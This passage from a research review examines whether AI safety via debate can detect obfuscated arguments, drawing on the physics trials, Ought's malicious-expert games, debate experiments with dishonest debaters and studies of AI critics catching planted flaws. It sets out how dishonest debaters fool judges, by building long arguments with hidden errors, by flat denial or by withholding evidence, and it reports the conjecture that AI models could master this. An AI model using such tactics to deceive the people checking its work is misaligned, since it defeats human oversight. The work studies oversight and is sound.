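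Another rule dealt with arguments that gave a misleading overall impression even though every claim in them was true. The honest player could make the next round about which answer the claims really supported. The team also had to change the scoring once players could state probabilities, because counting wins would reward overconfidence. If the honest player accurately says that a claim is 98% likely to be true and the dishonest player says 99.99%, the dishonest player's answer looks better in the 98% of cases where the claim is true.

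The remedy was to score each player by comparing the probability they gave the actual outcome with the probability their opponent gave it. We can measure this in bits, where a player gains one bit for giving the outcome twice their opponent's probability. The overconfident player gains about 0.03 bits when the claim is true but loses about 7.6 bits when it is false, and so loses on average. Debaters in training would then aim for the highest average score rather than the most wins.

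### The argument Barnes could not refute

Obfuscation had already appeared in 2019, in a debate where Barnes argued both sides. The question was how far water would squirt from each of two pipes. Barnes believed that without friction or other energy loss, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any correct argument for a difference would have to involve energy loss.

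The dishonest side based its argument on Bernoulli's principle. Under this principle, a fluid that stays at the same height and loses no energy has lower pressure where it flows faster. The dishonest side used this to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe than in the other, and that higher pressure should make water squirt farther. Barnes, the honest player, was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw.

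Because Barnes played both sides, she could hardly hide the error's position from her opponent, as a red-teamer who plants an error could. The example therefore meets the condition that neither debater can locate the error. It is otherwise weak evidence. The argument had only a handful of steps, so the error was hard to find because of the physics rather than the number of places to look, and a better physicist might have found it quickly.

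The rules also favoured the dishonest side, because they treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that a judge might have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more compelling. They didn't want to depend on that, because they thought comparing the overall strength of two large arguments would work less well in subjects the judges didn't understand. They don't report a judge's verdict for this example.

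### The search for better liars

In August 2020, Barnes asked for volunteers in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. They would test the rules by playing the dishonest side and trying hard to beat trained honest debaters. Barnes was looking for people who were good at physics, very good at argument and deception, and convinced that some dishonest strategy ought to win. She wanted them to be ruthless in the debates but cooperative in working out how to run the experiment.

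OpenAI offered the honest debaters $30 an hour and ideally wanted at least five hours a week from them for two months or more, so they would get serious practice. The questions were mostly harder ones from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, with some puzzles about probability and statistics. Screened Mechanical Turk workers would have five minutes to judge the final round. Barnes planned to begin with a small pilot, which she expected to expose flaws in the experimental procedure. If the pilot didn't reveal a problem with debate itself, the team would probably recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

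This plan could have produced a meaningful detection rate. It set motivated outsiders against practised players, and it came with a testable prediction that an honest debater who understands why the better answer is right, and has practised a bit, should win. But the team never published a count of wins and losses. When Barnes and Christiano reported again in December 2020, they described the problem they had found, with examples.

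### Dishonest trees and honest trees

The examples were argument trees for three physics questions, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, for instance, two "yes" answers should together show that "it speeds up" is correct.

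Such a tree can go wrong in two ways: an answer may not follow from the answers below it, or a dishonest answer may be obviously worse than its honest rival. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except by checking every node. At all the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the flaw. A reader of the ball example noticed that the honest debater had doubted every component equally, as one would expect from a person who knew only that the conclusion was false.

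Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of some honest trees for comparison, and these looked bad as well. In one case, expanding less than half of the argument already produced around 30 nodes. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. They wrote that a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest player, which is probably unreasonable to expect.

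The scoring rule described above can produce a figure like that. Suppose the honest player gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest player gives it 96%. The honest player comes out ahead only if the judge thinks the claim is at least 98.9% likely, so a layperson who is 97% sure of a correct statement about buoyancy would favour the dishonest player. Small doubts also add up. An argument that needs 30 independent steps, each 96% likely to be right, has only a 29% chance of being sound.

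Another honest tree, for the question "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes, but only one branch had reached a leaf. According to the accompanying account, the honest player would probably lose if the judge had to decide node 9, because the tree's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available. The honest player would have to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

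These honest trees are more troubling than the dishonest ones, because debate also fails if it can't get true answers accepted. But they were unfinished, and at least one had a weakness that its author could see how to repair. It is hard to tell whether they resembled the dishonest trees because honest arguments in physics have to be long and fragile or because nobody had yet had enough practice building good ones.

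Obfuscation also worked outside the structured format, and Barnes and Christiano linked to examples from free-text debates. They thought it was less clearly useful there, because a dishonest player can already be vague, change the subject or deliberately misread the opponent.

### How much did the trials establish?

Barnes and Christiano's report of December 2020 gave no detection rate, location rate or false alarm rate for obfuscated arguments. Four months later, on the AXRP podcast, Barnes said that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that people can build them. The team had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and judged that someone could become good at producing them with practice. She felt pessimistic herself, but didn't think the evidence was firm enough that others should necessarily agree. She also thought "experiments" was a slightly strong word for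 what the team had done.

They also had not tested whether the errors were as hard to find as they seemed. A commenter on the December report asked if they had shown the transcripts to other experts. Barnes replied, "Not systematically," and said she would be excited to see someone try. A few physicists reading the three dishonest trees could have given a first estimate of the location rate. Mixing in sound trees of the same length would have shown how often experts object to correct steps.

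The answer might differ between fields. Barnes told AXRP that an argument about mechanics might strike her as fishy because she knows that arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which kinds of argument were reasonable. One honest debater might therefore miss a flaw that another would find obvious, and the team's debaters had some feel for what a good argument looks like in mechanics.

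In the same exchange about other experts, Barnes raised the possibility that AI models could master this strategy even though people are not naturally very good at it. If so, even a large trial in which human liars usually lost would not have been very reassuring. The physics trials contain no evidence for or against this conjecture, because people made all the arguments. The published examples came from people who were looking for weaknesses in debate.

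Irving later described the trials more confidently. In the March 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he described a winning strategy that emerged among the human players, who steered the debate into an area where everything was confusing and sometimes fooled the judge. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that Barnes had quickly found and fixed a series of other flaws before getting stuck on this one. He gave no numbers in either account. Steering a debate into confusion is also a broader tactic than building a long argument with one hidden error, and a confused judge may give the wrong verdict even when the honest player knows exactly where the mistake is.

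Irving also told The Cognitive Revolution that the team had not thought of the problem theoretically before Barnes found it in the trials. In their slightly different 2020 account, Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with having pointed out several years earlier that the best play might take more computation than the debaters have. Their new claim was that people could often create this situation in ordinary language, with arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones. That observation, the trials' contribution, rests on the judgement of a few researchers who had spent many hours with these debates.

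### Ought's trials with malicious experts

Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to split difficult reasoning into small pieces, ran related trials at about the same time and did publish some numbers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game about music album reviews. Two experts read a whole review, and each proposed an answer to a question about it. One expert was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question started a new game with a new judge, who had to decide which expert's reply was honest.

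Ought could not yet show that the method worked reliably. One game ran for more than two months, with 22 participants and 42 subquestions, without answering the original question. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time devising them. This conclusion was about how judges should question experts, but it may well apply to liars too, since people may not discover the best dishonest strategies by playing casually.

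The numbers come from a simpler trial. Ought (2020) had experts write true and false claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews and build a small tree of supporting claims and quotations for each. Another expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. At least four people then judged each step without seeing the rest of the tree, and Ought rejected a claim if any step in its tree looked too unlikely. Of the 49 trees, 25 supported false claims. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance.

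The results depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' estimates. Taking nearly the lowest estimate for each step gives a single sceptical judge much more influence than taking the median. The table shows three methods for the larger trees, which had about four steps each.

| Estimate used for each step | Minimum to accept the step | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
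| Nearly the lowest | 23% | 24 of 25 (96%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 16 or 17 of 25 (64–68%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Median | 75% | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |

Ought's own figures for the middle row differ by one tree. The rule in the top row had a 96% detection rate, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims. Ought picked that rule after looking at the data, to keep false acceptances low. The judges disagreed so widely about individual steps that few of the possible rules performed well.

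Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under the middle rule. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The four supporting claims made this look plausible, and one mentioned the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The expert writing the rebuttal could not point out the gap because rebuttals could contain only quotations from the review.

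This problem differs from the one in the physics trials. Here an expert could locate the flaw by reading a single page, and better rules for rebuttals might have exposed it. We can therefore learn little from Ought's detection rates about arguments whose flaws neither side can find. Ought's false alarms are more relevant to the honest physics trees. Suppose judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, independently, and a single rejection is enough to reject the whole argument. A sound argument with four steps would be accepted about 66% of the time, and one with 30 steps about 4% of the time.

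## What happened in later debates when people or models were assigned the wrong answer?

Most debate experiments since the physics trials have assigned one side the wrong answer and left it to work out a defence. That side tries to win, but it isn't asked to look for weaknesses in debate itself or to build a particular kind of argument. If obfuscated arguments came easily to anyone defending a false conclusion, they should have turned up in these experiments. No study has reported them as a serious problem, but the debates were short, and the experimenters mostly counted verdicts and did not look for flaws that neither side could locate.

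### Competitive debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) at New York University had skilled people argue both sides. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, while the judge saw only a question about it and two possible answers. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters between turns and chose when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

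Dishonest debaters had reason to try hard, because their score depended on the probability the judge finally gave their answer and a separate leaderboard ranked people on their dishonest play. Judges still chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Every debate set one right answer against one wrong one, so 84% is also the detection rate. The highest accuracy judges could achieve was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer.

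Having an opponent mattered most when the evidence was easy to hide. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage, which an opponent could quote in a debate.

Judges reached the wrong verdict for other reasons. Michael and colleagues tagged each wrong verdict with one or more causes, and their percentages imply about 24 such verdicts. In 11 of them, the honest debater had left important evidence unused. In nine, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in seven, the dishonest debater had appealed to a mistaken intuition the judge already held. Six debates ended after a single round, before either side had answered the other.

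Only one of the 24 was hard to follow even for an attentive judge, the category closest to obfuscation. Michael and colleagues wrote that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their setting. Their error analysis supports this, but it covers only the debates that the judge got wrong and doesn't give a location rate. They also acknowledged that there might be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters failed to discover or gave up on too early. This is hard to check from transcripts, because a reader would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

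### Why a quotation leaves little room for obfuscation

The first experiments in which language models successfully played both debaters used the same kind of story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave each debater three rounds of 150 words and a tool for verifying quotations. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 54% and 78% in consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and science questions, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Both studies scored only the judges' verdicts, so they don't show whether an honest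 model that lost could have located the lie.

An obfuscated argument needs an error that neither debater can find, and arguments about a short story rarely contain one. If the dishonest debater claims that a ship's captain never meant to return, but on page nine the captain promises to be back by spring, the honest debater can find that line and quote it. The judge can read the quotation and knows that it is genuine, so the debaters don't need to break the dispute into further subclaims, and the argument tree is in effect one or two levels deep.

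Michael and colleagues tried to avoid questions that a single quotation would settle, so they kept only questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context. Even so, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the average story, a little under 1,000 characters, before the judge decided. A dishonest debater in this setting can leave out evidence, quote it out of context or give it a strained reading. An honest opponent who has read the story can usually identify the trick, but may find it harder to explain in time to an inattentive judge.

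The debates were also too short for a deep tree of subclaims. In the physics trials, the rules had each round split a claim into two to four subclaims and pursue one of them. Three rounds can produce at most 64 leaves, few enough for somebody to read them all. An argument with a thousand places to hide an error would have needed at least five rounds, even if every claim were split four ways. The human debates about stories averaged 2.7 rounds, and no rule made the players narrow the dispute each round.

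Kenton and colleagues raise a broader objection to tests with hidden texts. An advanced AI system would differ from its supervisors in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what it had read, and quoting a passage can't remove the differences in reasoning and knowledge.

### Code, and liars who were not good enough

The NYU group next tried a subject in which quotation would help less. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who couldn't program had to say what a short piece of code would output. Obfuscation has a better chance of working here because a program may perform many operations before it produces its result, and an argument for the wrong output can go wrong at any of them.

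The models argued too badly for the experiment to work. One function counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in a text, and a consultant had to defend the claim that it would return 1 for "Hello world". When the judge asked for evidence, the consultant appealed to the function's "abstract evaluative condition". Another consultant asserted that 14 is less than 5. A debater in the first pilot admitted that its own answer was implausible. Even people who had never programmed could see that something was wrong.

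Each pilot had only ten debates and ten consultancies, and the group then dropped the project. The experiment needed dishonest advisers who could exploit the judges' ignorance, and the judges' high accuracy in consultancy showed that it didn't have them, so the group didn't regard the outcome as a negative result for debate. Michael and colleagues had seen the same weakness in GPT-4, which fooled judges in only 13% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer. This is partly because developers train these models to be honest and helpful. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the instructions hinted at lying, so the group had to remove every explicit request to mislead.

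### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used later models, which could solve much harder problems, to test whether a critic helps a weaker judge assess a stronger model's work. Unlike in the other studies, no debater has to defend an assigned answer. A proposer solves a problem and argues for its own solution, and a critic decides whether to agree. Wrong solutions are therefore unintentional, and the proposer has no reason to hide the errors in them.

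The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), a June write-up of the work, the same researchers added competition mathematics, for a total of eight combinations of subject and model pair. They compared debate with a version in which the proposer argued alone. Adding a critic raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions the judge accepts and the share of wrong solutions it rejects, by about 6 to 14 percentage points in five of the eight combinations. It had no clear effect in the other three.

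Judges improved mainly by catching more errors. In the three code and logic combinations that improved, they endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

The researchers concluded that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability, which varies by subject. Below that level, the judge summarises the critic's objections without checking them. When there was no critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, but this fell to between 16% and 31% when there was one. The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, or it has nothing useful to add.

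Whether a judge meets this threshold doesn't depend only on how many problems it can solve. Debate helped gpt-oss-20B in mathematics but not in programming, where the model solved 59% of the problems on its own. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, yet debate raised its balanced accuracy by 14 points. With so few model pairs, the threshold is better treated as a description of these results than as a rule for predicting new ones.

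A judge above the threshold may still rely heavily on the critic. For the stronger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably err on harder questions, which would explain some of the gap, but the researchers suspected that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it. Their review of transcripts had found that this judge checked for itself in nearly every case, but that finding covers only correct verdicts.

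If the judge accepts the critic's objections without checking them, the gain in detection is little evidence that debate can handle obfuscated arguments. A critic who knew only that a conclusion was false could object that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge would correctly reject the argument even though nobody had found the flaw. The same judge would reject a sound argument whenever the critic wrongly suspected that its conclusion was false.

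Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their format, partly because the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. That assumption doesn't fit prover-estimator debate well, since it runs for many rounds. A better reason is that their proposers were not trying to deceive anyone. Their debates also gained little from depth. In the three code and logic combinations that improved, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

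One commenter on the June write-up objected that the method wasn't adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both this version and a zero-sum one.

### When a few fact-checks made judges worse

A small experiment that a researcher posted on an online forum in 2026 assigned sides and let the judge check some facts. The debaters, two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, argued over 106 questions about the history and politics of three invented continents. They had three rounds each and could read a page-long description of the relevant continent. The judge couldn't, but it could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement, and that model answered yes, no or not addressed.

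The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39.

| Questions the judge could ask | Judge the same size as the debaters | Much smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge was fooled more than four times as often with one or two checks as with none. The smaller judge also did worse, though the change is less clear. The zero in the last row is weak evidence that many checks solve the problem, since 39 debates without an error are consistent with a true error rate as high as 7%.

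The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge had checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checking model had marked it false. For example, one check was whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the result was no. The smaller judge's usual mistake was to check a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then accept the rest of the argument.

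That second mistake would also make a judge vulnerable to obfuscation. In the arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, almost every step is true, so a judge who checks a few will nearly always be reassured. The dishonest Llama debaters used simpler arguments. In a published example about a trade blockade, the dishonest debater accepted most of the facts but called one side's gains misleading and the other's losses temporary. This is a dispute about emphasis, and anyone with the page could identify the weak points. The researcher left open whether a liar could do better than argue for the wrong answer as convincingly as possible.

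### Flat denial

Carro and colleagues gave their human judges no text and told them not to look anything up. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater said that the United States had banned them and pointed to Concorde as proof that supersonic passenger aircraft existed. The dishonest debater denied that anyone had built a commercial aircraft that could reliably reach supersonic speeds, and argued that a government can't ban what doesn't exist.

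The honest debater can locate this error at once, but the judge has trouble knowing whom to believe. The experimenters had steered the dishonest side towards this sort of lie by requiring its arguments to fit a broad false position, in this case that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft. They feared that without such a rule, models trained to be truthful would drift into agreeing with their opponents in different words. The rule kept the two positions distinct, but it also discouraged arguments that mix many true claims with one subtle error.

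The study had 507 human participants across five experiments, but its main result for debate with a single judge comes from 92 of them. After reading a debate, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and four switched the other way, which left 39 who chose the false statement. A confident denial was apparently enough to cause those 39 errors, so obfuscation isn't needed to explain them. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

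Results for AI judges varied by model. When the experimenters gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. Most of these judges probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so they had less to learn from a debate and more chances to be misled by it.

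Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple, because the questions need specialist knowledge but not long chains of reasoning. They also point out that assigning statements tests debate against an average falsehood, not the worst one. A debater assigned to deny that Concorde worked has a weak position. If it could choose its own answer, it could look for a false claim that was much easier to defend, and a reward for winning would give it a strong incentive to do so.

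### Few deep debates or many shallow ones?

The comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post include an exchange about how to design better experiments. Barnes objected to baseline comparisons partly because a statistically significant difference usually takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. She preferred fewer, deeper debates. Irving said her high standard of reliability had set her physics trials apart from some of the later work, and encouraged her to discuss the details with Jacob Pfau.

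In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael presented consultancy as a way of measuring progress. Without such a baseline, an experimenter who finds that judges are right 84% of the time can't tell whether the opposing debater contributed anything.

The numbers mostly support Barnes's point about the effort involved. If debate really reaches 84% accuracy and consultancy 74%, an experimenter needs about 260 sessions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Michael and colleagues had 250 sessions in total with human debaters, and collecting their data took from February to August. By contrast, 29 correct verdicts in a row are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 correct verdicts in a row, so the advantage disappears at stricter standards.

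However, a high standard isn't enough by itself. If judges had been right in every code debate, the format would have looked excellent even though the dishonest models could hardly put together a plausible argument. Consultancy, where a model argues unopposed, exposed this problem. A sensible experiment would first confirm that its dishonest models can fool a judge when they have no opponent, then test whether debate defeats those same models almost every time.

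An experimenter who records only the verdict won't detect obfuscation with either design. After each debate, the honest player could mark the step they believe is wrong, and an independent expert could check that step. This would take a lot of work across 500 quick debates but would be manageable across 30 long ones, which seems the best reason to prefer Barnes's approach for this question.

The choice of questions also matters. In the same thread, Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to the debaters but not the judge. The dishonest debater could describe a valid proof that isn't the one in the book. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, which is a matter of mathematical taste, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like. The test would work only if the debaters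 couldn't quote the textbook.

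## How often are deliberately planted flaws caught?

When researchers plant errors in arguments or scientific papers, AI systems catch anywhere from almost none of them to 99%. The rate depends on the kind of error, the system's instructions, and how the experimenters chose their examples. The experiments tested whether a system can notice what is wrong with flawed reasoning, as a critic or judge in a debate must, but none of them was a debate. Because the experimenters knew where the errors were, they could often check whether a system had found the right one.

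### Errors meant to fool non-experts

Recchia and colleagues took the flaws in FindTheFlaws from several sources. For the science questions, GPT-4 drafted arguments for wrong answers, and specialists, most of whom had doctorates, revised 165 of the 198 drafts. The specialists were told to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. Each argument also needed an unambiguous first error that other experts would agree on. For the mathematics questions, GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution and recorded the step, and the researchers checked the result.

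In some other parts of the collection, the flaws were not planted. The medical flaws are mistakes GPT-4 made, which clinicians then described. For law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, models wrote arguments for each of two opposing answers, and at least two experts marked every sentence. A sentence counted as flawed only if two experts objected to it.

The table shows how five models judged the science solutions, of which about 190 were correct and 190 flawed.

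| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | First error identified | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed solutions, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. It rejected at least 42% of the flawed solutions without identifying the expert's error. Some of this gap is due to strict scoring, which counted only the first error. Even a model that had the correct and flawed solutions side by side agreed with the expert about the first error only 74% of the time. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

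A model can also reject a flawed solution without studying it, by solving the problem itself and getting a different answer. Results on the programming questions suggest that a flaw is much easier to identify when the conclusion is wrong. For unsound arguments about code that usually reached the wrong verdict, the best model matched the experts' objection 61% of the time, compared with 24% for the best model on arguments that reached the right verdict for bad reasons. Individual programmers did about as well, at 60% and 26%, so some of the flaws in the second group may be ambiguous. In a debate about a question that the judge can't answer, only the debaters could check an argument by solving the problem themselves.

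### Gaps are harder to see than mistakes

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, compared two ways of checking a proof. In one, a model reads the whole proof and gives an overall judgement. In the other, the proof becomes a series of states, each listing what the proof has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Model judges then check whether each justification covers the entire change.

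If a proof divides both sides of an equation by x, someone reading it in ordinary prose may not notice that nobody has shown that x isn't zero. In the step-by-step version, the judge looks for that fact in the previous state and rejects the step if it isn't there. Saldivar and Slivinski therefore predicted that checking each step would help most with hidden premises (assumptions that a proof relies on but doesn't state) and invented citations.

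They tested this on 95 machine-generated proofs in 15 fields, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 did the judging both ways.

| Type of error | Step-by-step check | Single overall reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
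| Total | 90 of 95 | 79 of 95 |

The step-by-step check caught 12 errors that the overall reading missed, and missed one that the overall reading caught. The evidence that it helps with hidden premises is convincing. The evidence is much weaker for the other half of the prediction, that the format wouldn't help with arithmetic or misapplied theorems. The overall reading had already caught 41 of the 43 errors in the last three categories, so there was almost no room for improvement.

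Missing information was also hard to detect in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which tested eleven systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Models found nearly every error in the first version of the test, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how the authors had calculated their main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system's review raised the possibility that some had been left out.

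Sometimes the evidence of an error is in another document. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some of the errors misreported what a cited paper had found. Their own reviewing system, Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47% of these errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the models' training already covered that literature better.

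Zubeldia and colleagues also varied how obvious the errors were. A subtle numerical error might be a small mismatch between the abstract and the main text, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Detection generally rose as the errors became more obvious. Three of the strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, but the weakest missed nearly all the errors at every level.

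### Noticing a flaw and choosing it anyway

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a badly designed experiment. They reconstructed plans for experiments from published machine-learning papers, then had a model edit each plan so that the results would no longer properly support the claim. An edit might give one method more tuning than its rival. The typical edit changed roughly 21 words in a plan of about 1,050. Models saw the original and altered plans together, once in each order, and had to choose the sounder one.

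Anthropic's Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. It did worse when it scored each plan separately. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, it gave the original a higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Separate scoring is closer to the task of a judge who assesses one long argument without a sound version to compare it with.

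Models often noticed the flaw and chose the flawed plan anyway. One altered plan excluded certain failures from a win rate. A model called this a red flag when it read the original plan first, but praised the same exclusion when it read the altered plan first. Another model recognised that a plan gave the method information it shouldn't have had, but preferred that plan because the plan disclosed this. A debate could fail in the same way if the honest debater points to the flawed step but the judge decides the flaw doesn't matter.

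These percentages are also lower because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that models found easy. Some of the remaining pairs may have no real flaw, since checks by people with graduate training in machine learning suggest that about 86% are valid. In many of the others, reviewers saw the change as a reasonable alternative.

### More critics and better instructions

In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all eleven systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the benefit came from differences between systems. But the systems also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and we would expect the combined reviews to catch all 100. The seven errors that every system missed were deletions, and a few more similar critics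 would probably miss them too.

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code with the same model and tools but two different prompts. With a one-sentence request for a referee's report, it caught 29% of the errors in astrophysics and 34% in machine learning. With detailed instructions, it caught 61% and 73%. In the astrophysics runs, it wrote and ran programs to check the papers' numbers only with the detailed prompt. A low detection rate may therefore mean only that the critic didn't check thoroughly.

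In Litvak's test, the systems that caught more planted errors also tended to make more comments. But setting GPT-5.5 to reason harder cut its comments from 704 to 512, while its catches rose slightly, from 66 to 71. Even then, it made about 51 comments per paper and caught about seven planted errors. The eleven systems together made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, although many were probably duplicates. Unlike an editor, who can work through a long list, a debater has room for only a few objections and must know which ones to make.

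### Which tests measured false alarms?

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Some of the 3,641 comments may describe real problems already in the papers, and nobody has separated these from the mistaken ones. Ebadian and colleagues' main test has no separate false alarm rate, because the models had to choose between two plans.

Saldivar and Slivinski reported no false alarms on six sound proofs in an earlier, smaller test, but gave no result for the 15 sound proofs in their larger test. Their full system was cautious on ordinary questions. On 185 expert-level problems, it declined to certify 58 of the 155 correct answers, or 37%, compared with about 14% for a single overall reading with the option to abstain. These aren't quite false alarm rates, because a correct answer can have bad reasoning behind it and the system also declines arguments that it can't convert into steps. Still, some of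 the advantage of step-by-step checking could come from greater strictness, and results for the 15 sound proofs would have helped to settle this.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false positives using copies of the papers with no planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

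Their figure is the share of objections that are wrong, which can differ widely from a debate's false alarm rate, the share of sound arguments that the judge rejects. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% of the objections were clearly false. But a judge who rejected any argument that drew an objection might have rejected every paper. Of these studies, only FindTheFlaws provides detection, location and false alarm rates for the same set of arguments.

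### Why planted flaws are a poor substitute for obfuscated arguments

These tests all need a reliable record of what is wrong, so their designers kept flaws that a careful reader could recognise. The science specialists had to supply a clear first error. Recchia and colleagues left out the 20% of sentences in the surgery arguments that the experts disagreed on. Ebadian and colleagues discarded any altered plan whose flaw a reader couldn't detect from the plan and its background. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only objective errors with a definite location.

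An obfuscated argument would fail these quality checks because neither debater can find its flaw. A program with one planted bug is a poor substitute for such an argument if a competent programmer can find the bug by reading the code. A sprawling program that gives wrong results for reasons its own author can't work out is much more similar.

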